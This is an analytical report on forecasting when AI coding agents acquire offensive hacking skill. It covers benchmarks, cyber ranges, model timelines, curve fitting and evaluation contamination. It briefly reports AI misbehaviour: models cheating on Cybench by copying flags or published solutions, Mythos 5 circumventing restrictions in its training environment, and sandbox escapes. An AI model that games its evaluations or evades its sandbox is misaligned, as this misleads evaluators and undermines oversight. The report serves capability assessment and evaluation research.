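# Forecasting when general AI coding agents acquire offensive hacking skill

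## What is being predicted, and the terms used

A coding agent is a general AI model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human help. AI companies built these agents to do the everyday work of programmers. During 2025 and 2026, the strongest also became able to find security flaws in software and break into computer systems. Security professionals call this offensive work, while defensive work means repairing software and keeping intruders out. Forecasting here means estimating, from evidence available beforehand, when models would reach a given level of offensive skill. How accurate a forecast could have been depends on the level, because models passed some levels more than a year before others.

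### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make the software do something it should not, such as crash, leak private data or run an attacker's commands. An exploit is an input or program that successfully uses a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities go unnoticed for years. When someone finds one that the software's makers don't know about, security professionals call it a zero-day, because the makers have had zero days to fix it.

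Zero-days are useful for testing AI models because undiscovered flaws cannot have been described in the text a model learned from. That text includes published accounts of old flaws, so a model that reproduces a known flaw may only be remembering it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for testing a new model from Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, on zero-days.

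To use a zero-day, an attacker needs both vulnerability discovery, which means finding a flaw, and exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working exploit. The research group Epoch AI warned against conflating the two in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and AI models did acquire them at different times. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and Carlini and colleagues put its success at unaided exploit development near zero. A month later they reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, often wrote working exploits. Epoch AI similarly found public evidence of a large jump in exploit development with Mythos Preview, whereas earlier models were already very good at discovery.

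Being good at finding software flaws helps a model exploit them, and vice versa. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so a model that writes exploits well can check its own findings. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised few false alarms.

### How testers measure the skill

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Many security benchmarks borrow their tasks from capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which the organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, inside a system, and contestants prove they broke in by submitting it. A CTF task usually tests one skill. To test a whole attack, researchers use a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which the attacker must complete many steps in sequence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs both kinds of test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos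 Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, from the first look around a company network to full control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

The model works inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. It also has a token budget, the amount of text it may read and write on one attempt, which is a rough measure of effort and cost. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. A low score can therefore mean that the token budget was too small.

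Scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. Pass@1 is the share of tasks it solves on a single try, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k tries. If each try at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on any one try would score 10% at pass@1 and about 72% at pass@12, the measure OpenAI reports for its own CTF tasks. Pass@k is more relevant when an attacker can retry in private, but pass@1 is more relevant if a failure could set off an alarm and prevent another try.

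Benchmarks also saturate, meaning they become so easy that they no longer distinguish strong models from one another. Epoch AI blames saturation for some of the confusion over whether Mythos Preview was really better than its rivals. It gathered about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them on exploits, and found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code. Forecasters can therefore extrapolate from benchmark scores for exploit development, but for discovery they have mainly counts of reported flaws, which rise with spending as well as skill.

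### The models and their dates

A handful of models recur in the evidence. Where the date below is a "by", the model was already in use at that time.

- Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), by March 2026.
- GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI), by April 2026, when AISI included it in its published comparison on The Last Ones.
- Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), announced on April 7, 2026, and open only to selected organisations.
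- GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), by June 2026, when Epoch AI compared it with Mythos Preview.
- Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), June 9, 2026, the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Mythos 5 had restricted access, and Fable 5 was the version with guardrails for everyone, as Poireault reported in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (2026).
- GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".
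- Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards.
- GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), November 17, 2026, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Project Glasswing is the programme through which Anthropic gave outside organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before models of similar ability became common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations, many of them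 in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it moved the members into a wider scheme with three tiers of access, to which security professionals can apply.

The newest public result for the strongest current models, dated December 1, 2026, is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the public would not get the same behaviour from them. AISI has not yet published a Zero Energy result for any Anthropic model. The latest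 news on Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's own report of better vulnerability discovery, which Kovacs covered in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026).

### What counts as arrival

People who ask when AI learned to hack may have any of several events in mind, and the dates differ.

| Meaning of "arrival" | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a contest task | For expert-level tasks, not before April 2025 | AISI's CTF tests |
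| Finding one unknown flaw in real software | Before April 2026 | Flaws that Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser, in the account by Carlini and colleagues |
| Writing exploits reliably | April 2026 | Mythos Preview, in the same account |
| Completing a simulated network attack unaided | April 2026 on a weakly defended network; by November 2026 on a hardened one | AISI's two ranges |
| Being cheap and open to anyone | Partly, by autumn 2026 | Prices, public releases and reports of attacks |

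The second date is only the latest possible date for the first discovery of a flaw. Opus 4.6 had found many flaws by then, so the first find must have come earlier.

Suppose a forecaster had written in early 2024, when the best models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks, that AI would be able to hack by the end of 2025. If "able to hack" meant solving expert contest tasks, the forecast would have come true months before the deadline. If it meant writing exploits reliably, the forecast would have been about three months too early, and if it meant hacking hardened networks, at least eight months too early. Nobody can score such a forecast until its author picks one meaning, and preferably also a success rate, a budget and a rule about safeguards.

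Even under a single definition, the date a model acquired a skill is uncertain. A test result shows that the skill existed by that date, but the model may have had it months earlier. Anthropic's researchers had been testing Mythos Preview for about a month before the company announced it. GPT-6 Astra was released publicly in September, but AISI, which needed five months to build and secure Zero Energy, published the result in December.

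An official threshold can cover two different skills. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, if the model meets either of two conditions. The model must be able either to find zero-days and develop working exploits for them in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI's plain-language explanation of GPT-6 Astra's rating matches the first condition, while AISI's range is more relevant to the second. A correct forecast of the rating's date would therefore not, by itself, have been a forecast of when models would gain either skill.

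The last row of the table is the hardest to date, because low price, public access and freedom from safeguards did not arrive together. The price fell quickly. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview after the free credits ran out, and $8 for Mythos 5.2 seven months later. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but it has safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. The models without such safeguards are mostly open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it links partly to cheap, capable open models. The agency added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. So by autumn 2026 cheap,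 open models were helping attackers exploit known weaknesses, which is well short of everyone having access to Mythos-level skill. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and the six-month mark has only just passed.

### Two senses of "not specifically trained"

The claim that nobody specifically trained a model to hack can also have a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, the model's training included no security tasks, so it never practised finding flaws, writing exploits or solving CTF tasks for reward. In the weak sense, the training did not target security but may have included such tasks, since a large collection of programming exercises could easily contain some. Both senses concern what the model practised rather than what it read, because almost any model that learns from public text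 will have read a good deal about security. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its hacking abilities, which fits either sense.

If the strong sense holds, hacking skill is a by-product of general coding and reasoning ability, and forecasters should have been able to anticipate it from rising scores on ordinary coding tests. If only the weak sense holds, some of the improvement in hacking may come from the amount of security practice in training, which outsiders cannot see and a developer can change from one model to the next.

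A developer can also deliberately limit that practice. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi judges that Anthropic's Opus 5 is weaker at offensive security partly because the company avoided relevant training, although the model matches Fable 5 on many other evaluations. If that reading is right, hacking skill can lag general ability to some degree, and a forecast based on general ability alone will overestimate the hacking skill of a model whose developer avoided such training.

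## Whether the skill came without specific training

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known claim that hacking skill can appear without specific training. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model's abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They added that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing vulnerabilities and exploiting them. This is plausible because both tasks involve much the same work: reading unfamiliar code, working out why it misbehaves, and testing a fix or an exploit.

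The statement does not specify what share of Mythos Preview's training tasks were security exercises. System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards, add little. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The card does not break the data down by subject, and its introduction to the security tests does not mention whether the model trained on such tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic described the training data for Mythos 5.1 in almost the same words.

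A model can also practise hacking by accident. If a coding agent gets around a restriction in its training environment and still earns a reward for finishing the task, training reinforces the workaround. Anthropic saw Mythos 5 circumvent restrictions to complete tasks during internal use. If this happened often in training, the model would have had unplanned offensive practice, and a statement like Anthropic's would still be true.

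### The argument for targeted practice

AI companies train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast amount of text. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. This method works well for tasks whose results a program can check, such as solving a maths problem or writing code that must pass tests.

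The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks reinforcement learning on security tasks explains Mythos Preview's hacking skill. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), posted four days after the model's announcement, he guessed Mythos Preview was the first model to get serious training of this kind. He had no inside information and called the post highly speculative.

Millidge's main evidence is that Mythos Preview improved unevenly. It gained enormously on security, substantially on software engineering and less on most other things, and rival models still beat it in some areas. He expects a larger pretraining run to bring broad, modest gains. He argues that when one skill improves far more than the rest, the usual cause is that a company built training tasks for it, as happened with competition maths and programming in 2025.

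Security also suits the method because judging whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, there is plenty of free software to practise on, and Anthropic already had the infrastructure for training coding agents. The company had also been testing its models' hacking skill for safety reasons, so Millidge suspects it could turn those tests into training tasks with little extra work.

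Even on this view, general coding ability was necessary. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that succeeds, so a model that never succeeds at a task has almost nothing to learn from. Millidge thinks that skill at ordinary software engineering gave Mythos Preview its first successes at hacking. He and Anthropic disagree only about whether coding ability was enough.

If training tasks matter more than model size, as Millidge thinks, existing open-weight models should reach similar skill once someone gives them similar training. He expected this within about a year, which would mean by April 2027, and outsiders can check whether it happens.

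### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic had done some deliberate security training before Mythos Preview. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a small research team made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding flaws in code, repairing them and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided work on advanced exploitation and malware. On many security tests, Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Claude Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months earlier. On one benchmark, it found previously unknown vulnerabilities in 5% of software targets, against about 2% for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 was also better than Sonnet 4 in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the security work.

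In the same post, Anthropic called its models' earlier success at capture-the-flag tasks a by-product of building generally useful assistants. The post therefore supports both explanations, because the skill first appeared unplanned and the company then worked on it. Anthropic had people improving vulnerability discovery six months before it announced Mythos Preview, but it did not say in its April statement whether their work carried over to the new model.

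OpenAI made a similar disclosure in February 2026. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, is therefore a natural comparison, and the two scored about the same on some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no material change on professional-level CTF tasks at pass@12. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87% at pass@1.

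The launch post shows a larger gain on CTF tasks, from 67.4% to 77.6%, but doesn't state how many attempts the models had. Greater reliability on each attempt could explain both sets of results, since a less reliable model can still solve a task when given twelve attempts. But GPT-5.3-Codex also gained 13 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of general skill with command-line tools, so even the larger CTF gain could have come from general improvement.

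GPT-5.2-Codex is better evidence for the by-product explanation. OpenAI described it in December 2025 as having stronger security capabilities than any model it had released before, and it scored 87% on CVE-Bench. If GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI directly trained to find flaws, GPT-5.2-Codex reached that score without such training.

ITPro reported that Anthropic tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's security performance during training. According to Quartz (2026), the company then withheld security-focused training from Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic wrote that any security skill in Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, probably came from general ability.

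### Opus 5 as a partial test

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, provides the most useful evidence so far. It matched Mythos 5 on many general evaluations, but Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks. The company compared both models to the older Opus 4.8 with safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets on which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
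| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The first two rows come from an internal test on about 830 targets in 228 software projects. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the discovery rate doubled and success on the Firefox test rose from 9% to 52%, although Anthropic had withheld security training from both models. This is strong evidence that general improvement alone can produce a large jump in exploit development.

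Opus 5 also matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks, according to Anthropic's system card. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts. But Mythos 5 was much better at writing exploits, scoring 36 percentage points higher on the Firefox test and completing three times as many exploits on the open-source targets. Training Mythos 5 specifically to write exploits would produce that pattern.

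Other differences could also produce it. Anthropic does not rate Opus 5 above Mythos 5 overall, and the models may differ in size and in much else about their training. The comparison between the two Opus models is also uncertain, because Anthropic's effort to hold back Opus 4.7 may have carried over to Opus 4.8. If it did, Opus 4.8 was worse at hacking than its general ability would suggest, and part of Opus 5's gain only made up for that shortfall.

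A developer could settle whether the skill requires specific training by training two copies of a model the same way, except that only one gets security tasks. Short of that, it could publish the share of security tasks in each model's reinforcement learning. It could also publish scores from successive points in training, which would show whether hacking skill rose before the security tasks began. Outsiders can at most test whether targeted training gives open-weight models similar skill. If it did, that would show targeted training is enough to produce the skill, but Anthropic might still have produced it without such training.

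### Why a smooth gain can look sudden

Millidge's argument relies on treating a leap in one skill as a sign of targeted training. That inference is weaker if steady general progress can also produce leaps, and researchers have argued since 2022 about whether it can.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores alone would not predict such an ability. GPT-3 models, for example, scored near zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

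Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the apparent jump in ability. The usual test counts an arithmetic answer as right only if every digit is right. When they scored each answer by its distance from the correct string of digits, the improvement was steady. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, though they doubted that it explained every case.

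The same effect appears in exploit development. ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, gives partial credit for up to 16 milestones on the way to a complete exploit. Anthropic ran each model 410 times. In half of those runs, the test software urged the model to continue if it stopped early. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6 milestones in that half and Opus 5 averaged 10.1, less than twice as many. Across all the runs, Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. Counting only complete exploits would make the skill seem to have appeared suddenly.

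The jump still matters because an attacker gets little from an exploit that almost works. The all-or-nothing count is therefore a closer measure of the danger, while the partial scores are more useful for predicting the jump.

If a task needs n steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the model completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate on each step | Completes all 10 steps | Completes all 32 steps |
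|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% makes success on the ten-step task more than five times as likely. Longer tasks become feasible later and over a narrower range of per-step success rates. A model has an even chance of finishing ten steps when it succeeds at each one about 93% of the time, but it needs about 98% for 32 steps, the number in The Last Ones.

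Real attacks break the assumption of independence, and the errors can be large:

- **Retries.** An agent may notice that a step has failed and try again. If it always notices and gets one independent retry, 80% per step becomes 96%, and success on the ten-step task rises from 11% to 66%.
- **Clustered failures.** A model may find some targets easy and others very hard. Suppose it succeeds at every step on half its targets and at 60% of steps on the rest. Its average is still 80% per step, but it completes about 50% of the ten-step tasks.
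- **One hard step.** If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time, the model completes only 9% of the tasks. Progress on the other nine steps would barely help.
- **Mistakes with consequences.** An early error can make later steps harder, for instance by alerting a defender. Overall success is then lower than a calculation from each step's success rate in isolation would suggest.

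A forecaster who knows only the average success rate per step therefore can't calculate when a model will complete the whole task. They also need to know where the model fails and whether it fails in the same place each time.

Researchers have had some success in predicting jumps. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). It used the logarithm of the success rate, which makes a rise from 0.1% to 1% as visible as one from 10% to 100%. Testers have to run weak models many times to detect such low rates, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero in a test of fifty.

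In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave weaker models extra training on a task and found that the skill then appeared at a lower level of general capability. By varying the amount of extra training, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times the computing power would have the skill without the extra training. They tested school maths and general knowledge, among other things, but not hacking. The result is still relevant to Millidge's argument because it shows that targeted training can produce a skill earlier than general progress would.

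### What each explanation means for a forecaster

If hacking skill is mostly a by-product of general coding skill, forecasters can rely on general coding scores, and any company that builds a strong enough coding agent will get hacking skill too, even if it doesn't want it. Forecasters still have to turn smooth progress into a date, and partial-credit scores are better for this than counts of complete exploits.

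If targeted practice matters more, a new model could leap ahead with no warning from general benchmarks. The skill could also spread faster, since rivals would need suitable training tasks rather than a much larger model. Anthropic's disclosure about Sonnet 4.5, six months before Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's about GPT-5.3-Codex, two months before it, were the kind of public signal to look for. But both concerned finding flaws, so neither would have given a forecaster reason to expect a leap in writing exploits.

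The Opus 5 results suggest that general ability predicts vulnerability discovery well and exploit development less well. Two models that did about equally well on many general evaluations scored 52% and 88% on the same Firefox test, so a forecast for any single model needs a wide range. A forecast of when the first model will reach a given level should lean towards the early end of that range, because only one developer has to train for the skill.

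## Scores on capture-the-flag contests

Researchers have scored AI models on capture-the-flag tasks since 2023, so forecasters have several years of results to extrapolate from. Contest organisers had already built much of what such a test needs. A flag is either right or wrong, so a program can mark the answers, and the tasks run on isolated machines where an attack harms nobody. The contests range in difficulty from picoCTF, for secondary-school students, through university contests such as CSAW, to DEF CON's contest for experts.

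### InterCode-CTF

*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 picoCTF tasks, of which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 40. In March 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model had solved 24 of 81, and in September an agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 81 of 85, or 95%. The totals differ because some teams left out tasks that no longer worked. The strongest models saturated the test within about a year and a half of its release. It is still hard enough to test small models that run on local machines, and *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) used it for that purpose.

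Much of the final gain came from the scaffold. With a basic one, GPT-4o solved 30% of the tasks on a single attempt. Turtayev and colleagues gave it more tools and more steps, had it plan ahead, and allowed five attempts at each task. A second model, o1-preview, did the planning in the 95% run, but the score was still 92% when GPT-4o did the planning too. Anyone who had tested GPT-4o once with the basic scaffold would have seen it solve only about a third of the tasks it could solve.

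### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test, with 40 tasks from four professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024. It rates each task by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. InterCode-CTF's creators took an average of 3.5 minutes per task on their own benchmark.

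Cybench has an unguided and a guided version. In the unguided version, a model gets the task's files and has to find the flag by itself. In the guided version, it answers a series of smaller questions, such as which file contains the vulnerability, and gives the flag as its last answer. Published score histories use the unguided version.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best unguided score in the original paper, solving 7 of 40 tasks (17.5%). Without guidance, none of the eight models solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Guidance raised the average share of flags they found only slightly, from 9.7% to 10.9%. They did much better on the smaller questions. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 47% on those but found only 10% of the flags unguided, so partial credit again measured skill that the all-or-nothing score did not.

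The best score then rose quickly:

| Date | Best unguided score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 17.5% | 40 |
| End of 2024 | 35% | Cybench, as reported |
| End of 2025 | 82% | Cybench, as reported |
| Early 2026 | 100% | 35 that Anthropic ran |

The two middle figures come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The security company Irregular reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that most of the rise came in the second half of 2025.

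The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because Anthropic left out five of the 40 tasks, which its infrastructure could not run. A model that solved the other 35 could score as low as 87.5% on the full set. But Anthropic's models also improved on the same 35 tasks. A web page of notes on the results, also titled *Cybench*, lists pass@1 scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Opus 4.6, each averaged over 30 trials per task. Mythos Preview also scored 100%, over 10 trials per task.

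### The UK institute's four tiers

AISI sorts its contest tasks into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Apprentice tasks suit someone with less than a year's experience, while expert tasks typically require at least ten years. Models completed 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023 and 50% in late 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

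Separate tiers help a forecaster because scores rise first on the easier ones. Expert scores stayed at zero until 2025 and then rose to 73% in about a year, but apprentice scores had been climbing since 2023. Percentages in different tiers are not comparable, though, because AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier tiers and up to 50 million on the two harder ones.

### AI teams in live contests

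Live contests pit models against people on new tasks. In March 2025 the research group Palisade Research and the contest platform Hack The Box ran a 48-hour contest with 20 tasks, all in cryptography or in working out how a compiled program behaves. Petrov and Volkov (2025) reported in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that four of the seven AI agents each solved 19 of the 20 tasks. The best agent finished 20th of 403 registered teams, in the top 5%. It was in the top 13% of teams that solved at least one task, since most teams solved none.

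AI agents did better than the organisers had expected. The organisers had used tests of their own agent to set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half the tasks. That agent solved 14, and their other entry, an adapted version of Anthropic's off-the-shelf coding agent Claude Code, solved 19. So specialists with a working agent underestimated what other agents could do at almost the same time, and a general coding agent needed little adaptation to do well.

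*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper about the winning agent, CAI, interpreted the near-identical scores as a sign that AI agents had reached a ceiling on standard contest tasks. A simpler explanation is that the agents ran out of tasks to solve. A week later, at Hack The Box's much larger Cyber Apocalypse contest, CAI solved 20 of 62 tasks. That still put it in roughly the top 10% of the 8,129 registered teams, or the top 21% of those that solved at least one task.

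In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran four agent designs, each with three Claude models, on 17 unreleased tasks during a 24-hour university contest. The best combination earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96 in model usage. Some tasks that were hard for people were easy for the agents, and vice versa. The time the first human team takes to solve a task is therefore only a rough guide to which tasks a model will solve next.

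### Extrapolating a score

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through rising scores eventually predicts something impossible. An S-shaped, or logistic, curve avoids this:

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here s(t) is the score at time t, L is the highest achievable score, t₀ is the date on which the score reaches half of L, and k sets how steeply the score rises. The curve's shape makes sense if a benchmark has a few very easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between. A steadily improving model solves a few tasks at first, then many in quick succession, and then the last few slowly.

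To fit the curve, a forecaster converts each score to its log-odds, ln(s / (L − s)), which should rise in a straight line over time. With L at 100%, Cybench's 35% at the end of 2024 becomes −0.62, and the 82% a year later becomes 1.52. The log-odds therefore rose by about 2.1 in a year. Extending the line gives these dates:

| Score | Date on the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | April 2025 |
| 90% | April 2026 |
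| 95% | End of August 2026 |
| 99% | June 2027 |

The curve gives about 87% for early March 2026, by which time Opus 4.6 had solved all 35 of Anthropic's tasks. The curve was almost exactly right if Opus 4.6 would have failed the five missing tasks, but more than a year too slow in the last part of its rise if the model would have solved them.

A forecaster at the end of 2024 would have had only two scores, the 17.5% from August and the new 35%. An S-curve fitted to them gives 87% for the end of 2025, which is fairly close to the actual 82% and closer than most forecasts in a survey at the time. A straight line through the same points gives a similar result, 82%, because an S-curve is nearly straight in its middle. The accuracy is partly luck, since two points are too few to check the curve's shape.

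The ceiling L is also a guess. Epoch AI points out that faulty tasks can make scores on a benchmark level off below 100%. If Cybench's true maximum were 90%, the curve would reach 95% of that maximum in March 2026, five months earlier than with a maximum of 100%. Some respondents to the same survey also used S-curves to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of ordinary software. The median forecast for that benchmark was 88%, and the actual score was 81%.

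Even a curve that fits the scores perfectly can predict only when models will saturate that one test. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench, yet Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits. The Cybench curve could not have predicted that difference, because both models were above the level of its hardest tasks. Forecasters can switch to a harder test, but they then have few scores to work with. They can also measure tasks by the time people need to complete them, a scale with no fixed maximum. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time on this scale at 4.7 months in February 2026.

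### Published solutions

Players often publish their solutions after a contest. A model may have learned them in training, which researchers call contamination, or it may look them up during the test.

Contamination can severely inflate scores. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier result in which a Claude 3 model beat the median human score on the 2022 CSAW finals but earned no points on the 2023 finals, which were held after its training data ended. They chose recent tasks for Cybench to avoid this problem. Apart from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, nearly all the successes in their paper were on tasks newer than the model's training data. Cybench no longer has that protection, because all 40 tasks date from 2024 or earlier and a model trained in 2026 could have been trained on solutions to any of them.

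The effect of contamination on a particular score is harder to establish. Turtayev and colleagues asked their agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of those took only a step or two, which suggests the tasks were simple. But while working on one task, the agent used a web address that belonged to another, a possible sign that it had memorized the set. The team concluded that some tasks had probably been in the training data, but still believed that most of the improvement was genuine.

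In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested three older models on a reused set of CSAW tasks and in five live contests in 2025. The models solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the new ones. Contamination probably explains part of the gap, but the new tasks may also have been harder, since the researchers did not choose live contests to match the old tasks in difficulty. When they told agents not to rely on remembered solutions, success on the old tasks fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, though that instruction may also have discouraged agents from using legitimate knowledge.

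Looking up answers can inflate scores even more. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent web search, its score on the old tasks rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to copy a flag or use a published solution. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman reported much less cheating in tests at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where at least 0.3% of Cybench logs contained a success due to cheating. CAISI identified three cases involving GPT-5 and one involving o3.

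*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough audit, found far more cheating. It tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, with web access and at first no rule against cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37% of those passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate to 26.1%.

The lower figure of 26.1% understates what the models could do, because a model that looks up an answer might have solved the task anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, only 8 of them without cheating. After the researchers told it not to cheat, it passed 20, all without cheating. Across the 21 models with valid results under that rule, the success rate without cheating was about 36%, much closer to the original pass rate. Scores from tests that forbid or prevent cheating are therefore more useful for forecasting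 than scores that exclude cheated passes afterwards.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) argues that records of each attempt can show which successes a model earned, whereas existing contamination detectors assess only a benchmark as a whole. AISI manually reviews such records for the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge none of those results includes successful cheating.

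Private tasks are less prone to contamination than public ones. Irregular keeps its tasks secret, and on its hardest ones the leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Cybench scores climbed steeply over the same months. Since nobody had published solutions to Irregular's tasks, contamination can't explain most of the rise, even if it raised individual Cybench scores. Irregular changed scaffolds between tests, which may account for some of the improvement.

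### Scaffolds and repeated attempts

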